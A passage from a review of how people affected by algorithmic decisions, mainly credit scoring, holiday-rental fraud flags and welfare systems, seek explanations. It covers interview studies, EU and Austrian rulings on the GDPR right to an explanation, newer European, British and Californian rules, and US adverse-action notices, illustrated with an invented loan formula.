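Many of the technical questions came up only after participants had the list, and some people read them out word for word, so the last figure may overstate the demand for technical detail. Most questions about data also came from the second round. Without the list, people still asked which facts about jobseekers the system used, what mistakes it made and what its limits were. Nine of the 24 participants were counsellors, care workers or doctors, who would have used the systems in their jobs.

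Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, studied a case closer to a decision about a particular person. They interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to short-term guests, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Neighbours and rental platforms send Amsterdam reports of illegal holiday rentals, and the city had planned a system to estimate how likely each report was to be right. Officials would decide which reports to investigate.

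Participants read an invented letter with their name and address on it. The letter warned them about renting illegally, mentioned a possible penalty of up to 21,750 euros, and gave them six weeks to object by phone. After discussing it, they received an information sheet about the system with a simulated SHAP explanation of their case. All 21 had at least a bachelor's degree, so they were probably better prepared for such a letter than many people who might receive one.

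### Requests that an input-to-decision account could answer

Everyone in the holiday-rental interviews first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. They needed the reason to work out what had gone wrong. Either they had broken the rules, the city had overlooked their licence, or they had not rented out the home at all.

The simulated explanation didn't help them with this. It listed inputs with numbers, such as +3.87 for the street code, +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous, and +0.63 for the floor area. One participant objected, "Tell me the things I have actually missed. Don't give me these numbers."

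This is weaker evidence against input-to-decision accounts than it looks, because the numbers show why the report got priority, not what the supervisor found. According to the information sheet, the system only estimates the probability of fraud, and a supervisor then investigates whether the owner has broken the rules. An account of the whole procedure might have included two facts the owner could have checked: an inspector met tourists at the address on 3 July and found no licence in the register.

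The invented lender can give a useful answer more easily because its score determines the outcome. "One missed payment: −10" identifies something that counted against the applicant and that the applicant can dispute, whereas a street code doesn't identify anything the owner did.

The more people could do with the information, the more they wanted to know. Those who knew little about AI mostly weren't interested in how the system worked, because they weren't sure how to use this in an objection. People who knew somewhat more asked about the data so they could raise questions about bias and privacy. Only those with experience of fairness in AI wanted to challenge the weights or how the developers had built the model.

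Almost everyone wanted the information to be short and relevant to their own case. One participant suggested a diagram of the case, with the details at the end for anyone who wanted them. A lender could put the recorded inputs, the score of 54 and the threshold on the first page, and the full formula on the second, though some people might never read the second page. A few participants said they would not have read the information sheet if the interview had not required it, yet some found grounds for objecting only when they read it.

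Lawyers also struggled with standard explanations of a refused loan. In *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), nine experts on European data protection law filled in a questionnaire in the role of a bank's legal adviser, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. The explanations came from SHAP, LORE and DiCE, the last of which produces several different counterfactuals. The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete, and several wanted plain text alongside or instead of plots. They preferred explanations of the individual case to a SHAP chart of how the model behaved in general.

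The experts had mixed opinions about the counterfactuals. One thought they would make a customer happy by showing how to improve an application, but would not help anyone judge whether the bank had discriminated. Another pointed out that customers could check whether the bank had entered their data correctly. That benefit probably came from the customer's data, which the researchers printed next to the counterfactuals.

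The experts also complained that LORE's rules did not make clear what would happen if the customer's other circumstances changed. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job and loses three years' worth of points would have the same complaint. But the experts were imagining a bank customer, and a refused borrower might have cared about other things.

### Requests for a justification

Participants in the voting study asked 18 questions about the intention behind a system, mostly about the system for jobseekers. One person wanted to know what benefit society expected from it. Schmude and colleagues quote two questions about intention, both from professionals (a personnel counsellor and a care worker), so it is hard to tell how often jobseekers and retired people asked about it.

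Schmude and colleagues report that people who saw high risks tended to ask about intentions, while people who saw low risks asked how the system worked. This pattern comes mainly from comparing the two systems. The wristband group thought from the start that the wristband had low risks and high benefits, and they asked 30 of the 31 questions about practical operation. Opinions about the jobseeker system varied much more. But people have to charge and wear a wristband, so they would have practical questions about it even if they thought it was dangerous. Separating the two explanations would require comparing people who disagree about the risks of the same system.

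Schmude and colleagues suggest that the questions about intentions also had to do with the job agency, since people's opinion of an institution affects how they see its systems. The same could happen with a lender. An applicant who trusts it may ask only how to get approved next time, while one who suspects it of trying to get rid of poorer customers will ask what the score is for.

An accurate description of a system's inputs can lead people to demand reasons. One counsellor asked what "regional labour market" meant, learned that it partly stood for where a jobseeker lived, and called this "quite discriminatory". The answer turned a question about how the system worked into an objection to its rules.

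In the holiday-rental interviews, many people wanted to see the policy behind the warning so they could check whether they had broken it and whether the decision had a proper legal basis. Some admitted that they might not have known the rules and said they would accept a first warning if the city gave good reasons for it. Data protection experts in two of the six expert interviews also made a strong argument for adding a justification to the explanation.

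*A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System* (2020) describes a different objection, which families in the system raised in workshops with child-welfare workers and service providers. Participants felt that the algorithms judged families by their deficits, and they questioned whether the data were biased. The loan formula is open to a similar complaint, because it takes off ten points for a missed payment but adds nothing for payments made on time. Showing the sum that ends in 54 would not answer that complaint, because the lender would have to explain why it ignores a good record.

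Even an honest justification may not help much if the policy is bad. For *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues asked 14 experts on AI regulation to advise a fictional welfare recipient whom a French system had flagged for possible fraud. One thought she "doesn't stand a chance" because the system used indicators that were biased against people like her and that she could hardly change. Several experts believed individual explanations and appeals would achieve little until the policy changed. The experts were not welfare recipients, and a recipient whose file contained a simple mistake might still welcome an explanation.

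### Confidence without better understanding

In the voting study, nine of the 24 people became more confident in their decision after getting answers to their own questions. Most rated their understanding the same as before, and six rated it lower. Only a few had given low ratings to begin with, although one person explained a high rating by saying they had watched television programmes about AI.

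A lower rating can be a sign that someone has learned something. One jobseeker said that talking about the system had made them realise "that I don't understand it". These figures compare two feelings, because the researchers did not test what anyone had understood. An applicant could likewise leave a conversation with the lender more certain that the refusal was right, without knowing whether an income of 45,000 euros would have been enough.

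Some participants relied on other people's judgment, asking what their families or the job centre's employees thought. One asked the researcher, "Would you have said yes to this system?" This can be sensible when the subject is complicated, but it depends on choosing the right person. A refused applicant who asks the lender's staff whether the refusal was fair may not get independent advice. Other participants said they would probably not care about the system even if somebody used it on them, because it didn't interest them or they thought their opinion wouldn't count.

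### Requests for a person or a procedure

Many requests in the holiday-rental interviews were for help, which neither an explanation nor a justification provides. People wanted to discuss the reasons for the warning with an official who could clarify technical terms. If they objected, they generally wanted a human reviewer, because they thought a person could handle unclear cases and an AI system could not change the result. They hoped this reviewer would listen and look for a solution with them, and many thought the reviewer should be an expert in AI.

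Many participants asked for an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, because the authority would still have more power and knowledge than they did. This person could put questions to the authority for them and would know about similar cases. Vredenburgh likewise wanted institutions to pay for such guides.

Participants thought it would be more realistic to challenge the system itself as a group. People who had received the same letter could compare their cases and look for a shared error. One participant said that if others got the letter too, they could form a consortium to discredit the system, but that someone who was the only one in their circle to get it wouldn't immediately try. By comparing cases, people could also notice errors that aren't apparent from a single letter, such as a lender regularly confusing customers who have the same name.

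In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop* (Schmude, Pahr and colleagues, 2026), social counsellors, who help people with such disputes, took part in designing an interface for understanding and contesting the results of a welfare-fraud detection system. They too gave priority to information about the procedure, along with tools for exploring the model's predictions. They also wanted explanations to be short, easy to understand and careful about the emotional effect on clients. The researchers concluded that explanations can help counsellors find grounds for a challenge and talk to their clients, but that human intervention remains crucial. Counsellors' knowledge comes from people who ask for help, and people who don't ask may need something else.

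Information about procedure would include where the refused applicant should send an objection, by what date and with which documents. The lender's letter could explain the score perfectly and leave all of this out.

Participants in the holiday-rental interviews also agreed that it was not their job to correct the system's mistakes. A few wanted compensation for the time wrongly flagged people would spend objecting. One thought that employees should contest the system's results before sending any letters. Another said that the city should take responsibility even if an outside company had built the system, because citizens have no way of knowing who built it. Participants also suggested certifying the system before use, running it for a trial period, and consulting the people it would affect during development.

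One participant proposed that the city contact the person before issuing a warning, give its reasons, and discuss them to make sure that the system had not made a mistake. If it had, a human reviewer would stop the system from flagging that person again. In the loan example, the lender could call the applicant and say, "We have a missed payment on file for March. Is that correct?" The applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payment would need only that fact, not the formula, to spot the mistake, and the lender could look into it before refusing the loan.

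Such calls cost money, and Yurrita and colleagues recognise that public authorities may not have the staff to give people all the support they asked for. One of the 14 regulation experts predicted that an agency that explained its decisions properly would be "submerged by requests and contestation". But some of those requests would concern real errors, and without them the people the agency had wrongly flagged would bear the consequences.

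### People who had really been through a refusal

Neither the Austrian system for jobseekers nor the Amsterdam system had gone into use, so the participants who discussed them had to imagine how they would react. There is much less evidence from people who were actually refused. Olckers and colleagues surveyed rejected job applicants but did not interview them. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) draws on interviews with nine people who had applied for a credit card, but the researchers did not require participants to have been turned down by a bank.

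The closest evidence comes from *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024), a study of land and housing applications that officials decided without algorithms. The researchers interviewed 20 applicants for land deeds near Chennai in India, all from the Irula, a marginalised Indigenous community, and six people who had sought or used housing assistance in the Boston area. They also interviewed officials and people who help applicants.

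One woman near Boston applied for priority status, and the housing authority refused. A case manager who understood the reasons for the refusal guided her through an appeal, which she won. When the researchers asked whether she knew in the end why the authority had refused, she answered, "I still don't understand actually why we were denied." She said much more about the distress of losing her previous home.

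Her case shows that people can successfully contest a decision they don't understand, as long as someone helping them understands it. The explanation was still useful because the case manager used it. A lender that writes only for the applicant may therefore leave out details an adviser would need.

Without the case manager, she might not have appealed. She was an immigrant from El Salvador, felt grateful to be allowed to live in the United States, and did not want to cause trouble. Even after winning, she said she would not appeal again. Applicants also generally had only ten days to answer the housing authority's letters. According to one authority's director, some appeals took place just so staff could explain what an application required. Clearer instructions at the start might have prevented those appeals.

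In the Indian villages, applicants were more willing to challenge officials but feared retaliation, a fear that a better explanation would not have removed. Residents of one village said a local leader had given them low priority for housing because they had not supported him in an election. Some women were reluctant to meet officials alone because they felt they could not speak well enough. Coordinators from a local organisation went with them, and sometimes several families sent a letter together.

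*Understanding Contestability on the Margins* also cites research on vulnerable people subject to AI decisions about loans, jobs and medical diagnoses. Their feelings of indebtedness and obligation were more prominent than scepticism or a sense of injustice. If refused borrowers feel the same way, a lack of complaints is not evidence that a lender's records are correct. Interviewers who ask people what they would need to object may also overlook those who would never object.

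## Legal duties, court rulings and the explanations people received

People who object to an automated refusal can sometimes rely on a legal right to an explanation. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, contains one. It mentions "an explanation of the decision" only in recital 71, part of the non-binding preamble, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded in 2017 that the GDPR contained no such right. But Article 15(1)(h), which is binding, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The EU's highest court ruled on the meaning of that phrase in 2025.

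### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone company refused to enter into or extend a contract with a customer whom the judgment calls CK. The contract would have cost 10 euros a month. The company relied on an automated assessment by a credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her not creditworthy enough.

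CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to disclose the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold anything further. It had already given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The agency had to provide meaningful information or explain properly why it could not.

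What the agency told CK also contradicted the refusal. It said her credit standing was very good, but the phone company had turned her down because of the same agency's assessment. Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the Vienna administrative court that later took up the case, thought it highly likely that the agency's information was untrue.

CK then tried to have the 2019 ruling enforced. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for this, rejected her application on the ground that the agency had already told her enough, although the agency had added nothing since losing in court. When CK challenged the city's decision, the Vienna court had to specify exactly what the agency owed her. It appointed a university professor as an expert, who listed the minimum:

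- the data about CK that the agency had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind her score
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to get a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could then have checked whether the agency's account fitted other people's results. Because the list could reveal other people's data, and the agency was still claiming trade secrecy, the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the right covered.

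### What the Court of Justice required

The Court answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the ruling that CK was trying to enforce. It held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The Court arrived at this phrase partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The English version says "logic", the Czech version uses a word for procedure, and the Polish version uses a word for principles. The Court treated these meanings as complementary.

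The Court's main argument was that the information is meant to help people use their rights under Article 22 of the GDPR to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it. They cannot do this effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court read Article 15 together with recital 71 and found "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. In the loan example, the applicant could therefore ask how the lender scores people and how it arrived at 54.

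Sending a customer a complex mathematical formula, "such as an algorithm", or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But a company cannot refuse to give an explanation on the grounds that its system is complicated. The customer must be able to understand which of their data the system used. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The matching sentence of the judgment omits those words, although an account of the procedure could hardly leave out how the data were used.

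The Court probably did not have the loan formula in mind when it excluded complex formulas. The formula and the applicant's three figures would together be shorter than most refusal letters. If the lender used a neural network, however, neither a list of its weights nor a record of every multiplication would help the applicant understand the decision.

The Court also said that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The loan applicant, for example, might be told, "With 47,500 euros, we would have approved the loan." The Court offered this only as an option, and did not say how many changes a company should mention or who chooses them. Some commentators nevertheless treat it as a requirement. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) lists it among the things the person must be able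 to understand, and the German blog datenschutz-notizen includes it in the information owed about the individual case.

The Court placed checking data under another part of Article 15, the right to see the data an organisation holds about oneself. Someone whose file contains another person's missed payment should therefore ask for both the recorded data and the explanation. A lender could easily put both in one letter.

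On the conflict between CK's good score and the refusal, the Court said that if the agency had withheld the profile that actually went to the phone company, she could use the right of access to get it. The agency would also have to explain any difference between that profile and the result it had reported to her. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation, and the Court's answer mentions neither the formula nor other people's scores. The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be true, but they don't give the customer a way to check it.

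If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer gets. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret, and the Court held that this rule was incompatible with the GDPR. Within two weeks of the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular about it to the trade body that represents credit agencies.

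*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* concludes that consumers still have no direct right to learn how agencies weight their data. That seems too pessimistic. An agency can send the authority the information it considers secret, but it must still give the customer an intelligible explanation.

### The ruling and the 2017 definition

The Harvard group's "human-interpretable description of the process" is close to the Court's test. Under both, an explanation must show how the inputs led to the decision, and a printout of the system's internal workings would not be enough. They differ more on who must be able to use the explanation, and when.

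In their 2017 paper, Doshi-Velez and Kortz wanted an observer, who could be an expert, to be able to tell how far an input had influenced the output. The Court instead requires an explanation that helps the affected person contest the decision. Doshi-Velez and Kortz would also have accepted "too complex" as a reason for not explaining a small proportion of decisions, but the Court does not accept that reason for any decision.

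The GDPR also helps the refused applicant by letting people subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects ask for an explanation without pointing to any error. The 2017 paper's standard required some sign of an error before anyone owed an explanation.

The Court didn't settle one of the difficulties raised in the paper, which is whether a company may explain its system's decisions with a post-hoc method that predicts them correctly but works differently. The second lender calculates a required income for each applicant and always reaches the same decision as the first. If it wrote "You scored 54 and needed 60", it would describe a procedure it had not "actually applied", so on a strict reading the letter would fail the Court's test. But "With 47,500 euros, we would have approved the loan" is true of both lenders, and the Court suggested that this kind of information could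 be enough.

Neither the definition nor the ruling requires a justification. The agency must explain how it used CK's address, if it did, but doesn't have to defend the idea that an address indicates anything about how honest a person is with bills. CK can challenge that idea when she contests the decision, though she has to guess how the agency would respond.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

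The right under Article 15(1)(h) applies only to the solely automated decisions that Article 22 covers. Credit agencies used to argue that they only supplied scores and made no decisions. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA (C-634/21). It held that automatically calculating the probability that someone will pay is itself a decision if another company "draws strongly" on the result when it decides whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the customer could be left without an explanation, because the lender may not know how the score was calculated, and the agency, which does know, would not have to explain it.

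In October 2023, a service firm applied for an energy contract on behalf of a man in Austria. Within one minute, he received an email welcoming him as a new customer and another refusing him because of his credit rating. The energy supplier told him to direct any questions to the credit agency, KSV1870, but KSV1870's privacy notice said that only its business partners made the assessment.

The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) decided that both companies had made automated decisions, because no human could check an application, query a database, decide and write a message within a minute. It held that the supplier could automate its decision because it received at least 6,000 applications a month. Spending half an hour on each would have taken 3,000 hours, the work of about 18 full-time employees. The supplier still had to give the man an explanation. KSV1870's scoring was unlawful because it had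 neither a contract with him nor his consent, and the authority banned it from using his data this way unless he agreed.

More recently, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has limited the right to an explanation. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in April 2019. A lower court ruled that he was entitled to an explanation because a bad score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The agency's lawyers objected that it might then have to give an explanation for having perhaps contributed to some decision "somehow, somewhere, sometime". On 11 June 2026, more than five years after the man first asked for his data, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the lower court's ruling. It held that the right required a concrete decision about this man, strongly guided by the score, and that the lower court had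 not established that such a decision was made.

In July 2025, a Munich appeal court similarly held that it would not prohibit scoring unless the claimant showed that somebody had made a decision based substantially on the score (*Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, 2025).

This follows from the wording of Article 22, but it can disadvantage customers. A shop may stop offering payment by invoice at the checkout, and the customer may never learn that a score was the reason. The refused loan applicant is better off because the lender clearly made a decision. Both would still have the general right to see their recorded data, which applies even without an automated decision.

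### Explanations that courts and authorities rejected

KSV1870 had sent the energy customer a list of the variables that could go into his score and said that they could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The Datenschutzbehörde called this trivial, since no other effect is conceivable. KSV1870 also gave the direction of the effect for a few variables, but anyone could have guessed that payment problems lower a credit score and that owning property raises it. The invented lender could write an equally uninformative letter: "Your income, time in job and missed payments may affect your score positively, negatively or not at all."

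The authority gave both companies four weeks to provide a better explanation. They had to disclose which of the man's data went into the score and the mathematical and statistical principles of the calculation. They also had to say how much each input mattered, how it influenced the result, and what the score could mean for a contract. An average person had to be able to understand the explanation. A letter with the applicant's three inputs, the points for each, the total of 54 and the threshold of 60 would probably have met these requirements.

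KSV1870 also contradicted itself about where the data came from and what it had passed on. It first named its own group as a source, then said it collected data only from public registers. The man learned that the supplier had received a "PersonenProfil e-Commerce", but not what that was.

Before the authority decided, his complaints had led KSV1870 to recheck the score by hand and improve it, and the supplier to offer him a tariff, though a less favourable one than he had applied for. By then he had signed a more expensive contract with a competitor. noyb (2025), the privacy organisation that represented him, presented the authority's decision as a win, but the companies had four weeks to appeal. The published decision does not include the explanation he was due, so it is of little use as a model for other companies.

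The Federal Administrative Court applied the Court of Justice's test in May 2025, in a complaint separate from CK's. BVwG (2024), an earlier order in the same proceedings, had paused them until the Court of Justice ruled. The credit agency was probably the same one as in CK's case, since each had merged with another company on 29 September 2021.

According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the agency had answered a request for information in 2018 with three pages. It denied making automated decisions and claimed that it had no specific scores for the complainant. The court proceedings revealed that it had sent companies a score of 2.02 and a "traffic light score" of 2, which meant "very good creditworthiness". The agency also relied on trade secrecy, but it never specified what was secret and did not submit the material despite the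 court's repeated requests. Almost six and a half years after the complaint was filed, the court gave the agency four weeks to explain its procedure and principles.

This case shows why a right to an explanation needs someone with the power to inspect records. The complainant could have criticised the three pages as vague, but could not have known that the claim about missing scores was false.

German and Dutch courts have differed on how much detail to require. In April 2025 a regional court in Bavaria, LG Bayreuth (2025), required an explanation of which inputs affect a score, how, and with what weight, although the Court of Justice had not mentioned weights. It held that general information about the calculation was not enough and that trade secrecy did not prevent disclosure. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court required only aggregate weights, which describe how much each factor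 counts across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position.

For the loan formula, aggregate weights are enough. An applicant who knows the points for each factor, the 20 starting points and their own data can calculate the score of 54. But in a machine-learned model, a missed payment might lower one person's score by ten points and another's by thirty. An average of fifteen would explain neither refusal, and seems unlikely to meet the Court of Justice's requirement to explain the result.

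Regulators have fined some companies for poor explanations. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank 300,000 euros after it automatically rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit score and a high regular income, and would not tell him why it doubted his creditworthiness. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros, also over rejected credit card applications from people with good credit. datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes the Hamburg and KSV1870 decisions as enforcement of the SCHUFA ruling.

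*The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) reviews cases from courts and data protection authorities across the EU. It finds open questions about when the right applies, what an explanation must contain and how to balance the right against other interests, and argues that similar questions will arise under the EU's AI Act.

### Newer rules in Europe, Britain and California

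Several newer laws also give people a right to information about automated decisions. They differ in how much a human may contribute to a decision before the right no longer applies, and this difference may matter more to an applicant than the exact wording of the duty.

| Rule | Decisions covered | What the person can ask about |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated, with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied |
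| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8), since 20 November 2026 | Credit checks that involve automated processing of personal data | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of listed high-risk systems, with significant effects | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
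| UK GDPR, Article 22C, since February 2026 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision |
| California's privacy regulations, from January 2027 | Significant decisions where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment | The logic, the output and how the business used it |

Suppose the invented lender has an officer who looks at every score and could approve a loan below 60. If this review is genuine, the decision may fall outside the GDPR right. It would still come under the new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies whenever a credit check involves automated processing. The applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation, give their own view, and request a review of the assessment and the decision. The directive works through national laws and has applied for only about two weeks, so courts have had no time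 to interpret it.

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person takes part. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. In the loan officer example, the system's role would be to supply a score that the officer could overrule, and the main elements of the decision would presumably include the 54 points, the threshold and the officer's reason for following them. This is closer to an account of the whole procedure than of the calculation alone. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so for many loans the directive or the GDPR may take precedence.

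Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the main duties for listed high-risk systems, but the European Commission's proposal for the delay covered parts of Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that wording its date did not move. A lender could still argue that the right has no effect yet, because the postponed part includes the article that classifies systems as high-risk. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the published list, which already names credit scoring. Until a court decides, relying on the GDPR or the directive is safer.

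The British rules, as written, require less. Organisations must provide information about significant automated decisions and let people comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention, but the rules do not define what the information must explain. British courts may take the Court of Justice's recent rulings into account but are not bound by them. California's regulations describe more fully what the information must cover. They may offer loan applicants little help, though, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy act, including much of what banks collect from their customers.

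None of these provisions expressly requires the lender to defend the ten-point penalty. Górski's proposal that the European right include a legal justification would therefore add a duty that the texts do not state.

### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

A company that has to explain a complicated model must choose a method. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated common methods from 1 to 5 on properties that the Act might require, including faithfulness, stability (similar cases get similar explanations) and brevity. They then identified which properties each legal duty makes mandatory or desirable, and combined these requirements with the ratings into a compliance score between 0 and 1.

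SHAP scored 5 both for including only factors that matter and for not missing any that do. LIME scored 2 on each of these and 1 for stability. DiCE, which produces counterfactuals, scored 5 for including only factors that matter but 1 for stability. Two applicants with nearly the same data could therefore receive quite different advice, even if each piece of advice was correct.

The scores depend on the judgment of a few people. ChatGPT produced the first version, and the researchers changed every score after reviewing the literature. They say the scores are meaningful only for comparing the methods tested, and that a high compliance score does not prove compliance. SHAP's full marks also look generous, given mathematical results showing that its shares can reveal little about a model's behaviour near one applicant.

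The framework leaves out how a company presents the information, on the grounds that the law usually concerns content and a reasonable level of clarity. But the Court of Justice objected to algorithms because people could not understand them. SHAP values could be accurate and still be useless to the customer, like the numbers in the holiday-rental interviews.

### The American refusal notice

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, apply whether a person or a computer decides. A lender must generally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must either state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant did not reach the required score, or citing internal policy, is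 not specific enough.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that uses a scoring system can choose which reasons to give an applicant by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with an average. The average can be that of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or that of all applicants. The lender then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. The lender can also use other methods if they give substantially similar results. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

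Suppose these rules applied to the invented lender. Applicants who only just pass earn 42,500 euros on average, have been in their job for 2.5 years and have missed 0.4 payments. The averages for all applicants are 55,000 euros, 5 years and 0.5 missed payments.

| Points for | Income | Time in job | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 32 | 12 | −10 |
| Average of those who just pass | 34 | 10 | −4 |
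| Average of all applicants | 44 | 20 | −5 |

Compared with those who just passed, the applicant is six points behind on missed payments and two on income, but two ahead on time in the job. Compared with all applicants, the applicant is twelve points behind on income, eight on time in the job and five on missed payments. The regulation permits both comparisons, so the lender can truthfully list either missed payments or income first. As with SHAP, the order depends on the reference group. The first comparison seems more useful to someone who wants to know what kept them from passing.

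With that comparison, the notice might read:

> We cannot approve your loan application. The principal reasons are missed payments on credit obligations and your level of income. We obtained information from a credit bureau, whose name and address are below. The bureau did not make this decision and cannot tell you why we made it. You may request a free copy of your report from the bureau within 60 days and dispute any inaccurate or incomplete information.

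A real notice would also state the ban on discrimination and name the responsible federal agency. Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the paragraph about the bureau if the lender learned of the missed payment from a bureau's report. If the lender had used a credit score from the bureau, it would also have to disclose that score and the main factors that lowered it.

Regulation B includes a sample form that lists the reason "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The invented lender should not use this reason, because its formula does not include the amount requested. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually scored, even if the applicant cannot see how a factor relates to creditworthiness.

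But the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "level of income" as a reason without adding that 47,500 euros would have been enough, and the notice does not include the 54 points or the threshold of 60. The notice therefore answers the Harvard group's question about the main factors but not the one about what would have changed the decision. The Austrian authority might well have found it not detailed enough. For somebody with another person's missed payment on file, however, the American notice could be more useful than many longer explanations. The applicant learns what the problem is, where the information came from and how to dispute it, without having to ask for their data.

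The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, has issued two circulars on complex models. In 2022 it stated that a lender may not use a model too complex for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons. It added that lenders who rely on post-hoc methods must be able to check that the approximations are accurate, which may not be possible for some models. In 2023 it warned lenders against choosing the nearest reason from the sample form when the real one was different or more specific. The circulars interpret the rules, but Regulation B itself requires specific reasons, so lenders would have that duty without them.

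### Ordinary refusals

The European cases mostly involve people who, like CK and the energy customer, had good reason to be suspicious. Someone with a modest income and a missed payment on their record has less reason to be surprised by a refusal and may never ask for an explanation, even if the missed payment was someone else's.

Complainants also needed time and help. CK's dispute lasted for years, and noyb represented the energy customer. People who feared trouble or felt indebted to the institution, like some of the housing applicants in Boston and Chennai, are unlikely to appear in such records. Customers who received a good explanation had no reason to sue, so the number of complaints does not measure what proportion of refusals come with a bad one.

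False explanations that sound convincing may also be missing from the record. Authorities faulted KSV1870's list because it was obviously empty, and the Vienna court noticed the contradiction in CK's case because a very good score does not fit a refusal. If the agency had told CK that her score was poor because of her address, she might have believed the explanation.

A regulator could check the explanations in refusal letters by drawing a random sample of refusals, including those nobody complained about, and comparing each letter with the stored inputs. It could then rerun each application without the stated reason to see whether the decision changed, and ask the applicants whether the recorded facts were true.
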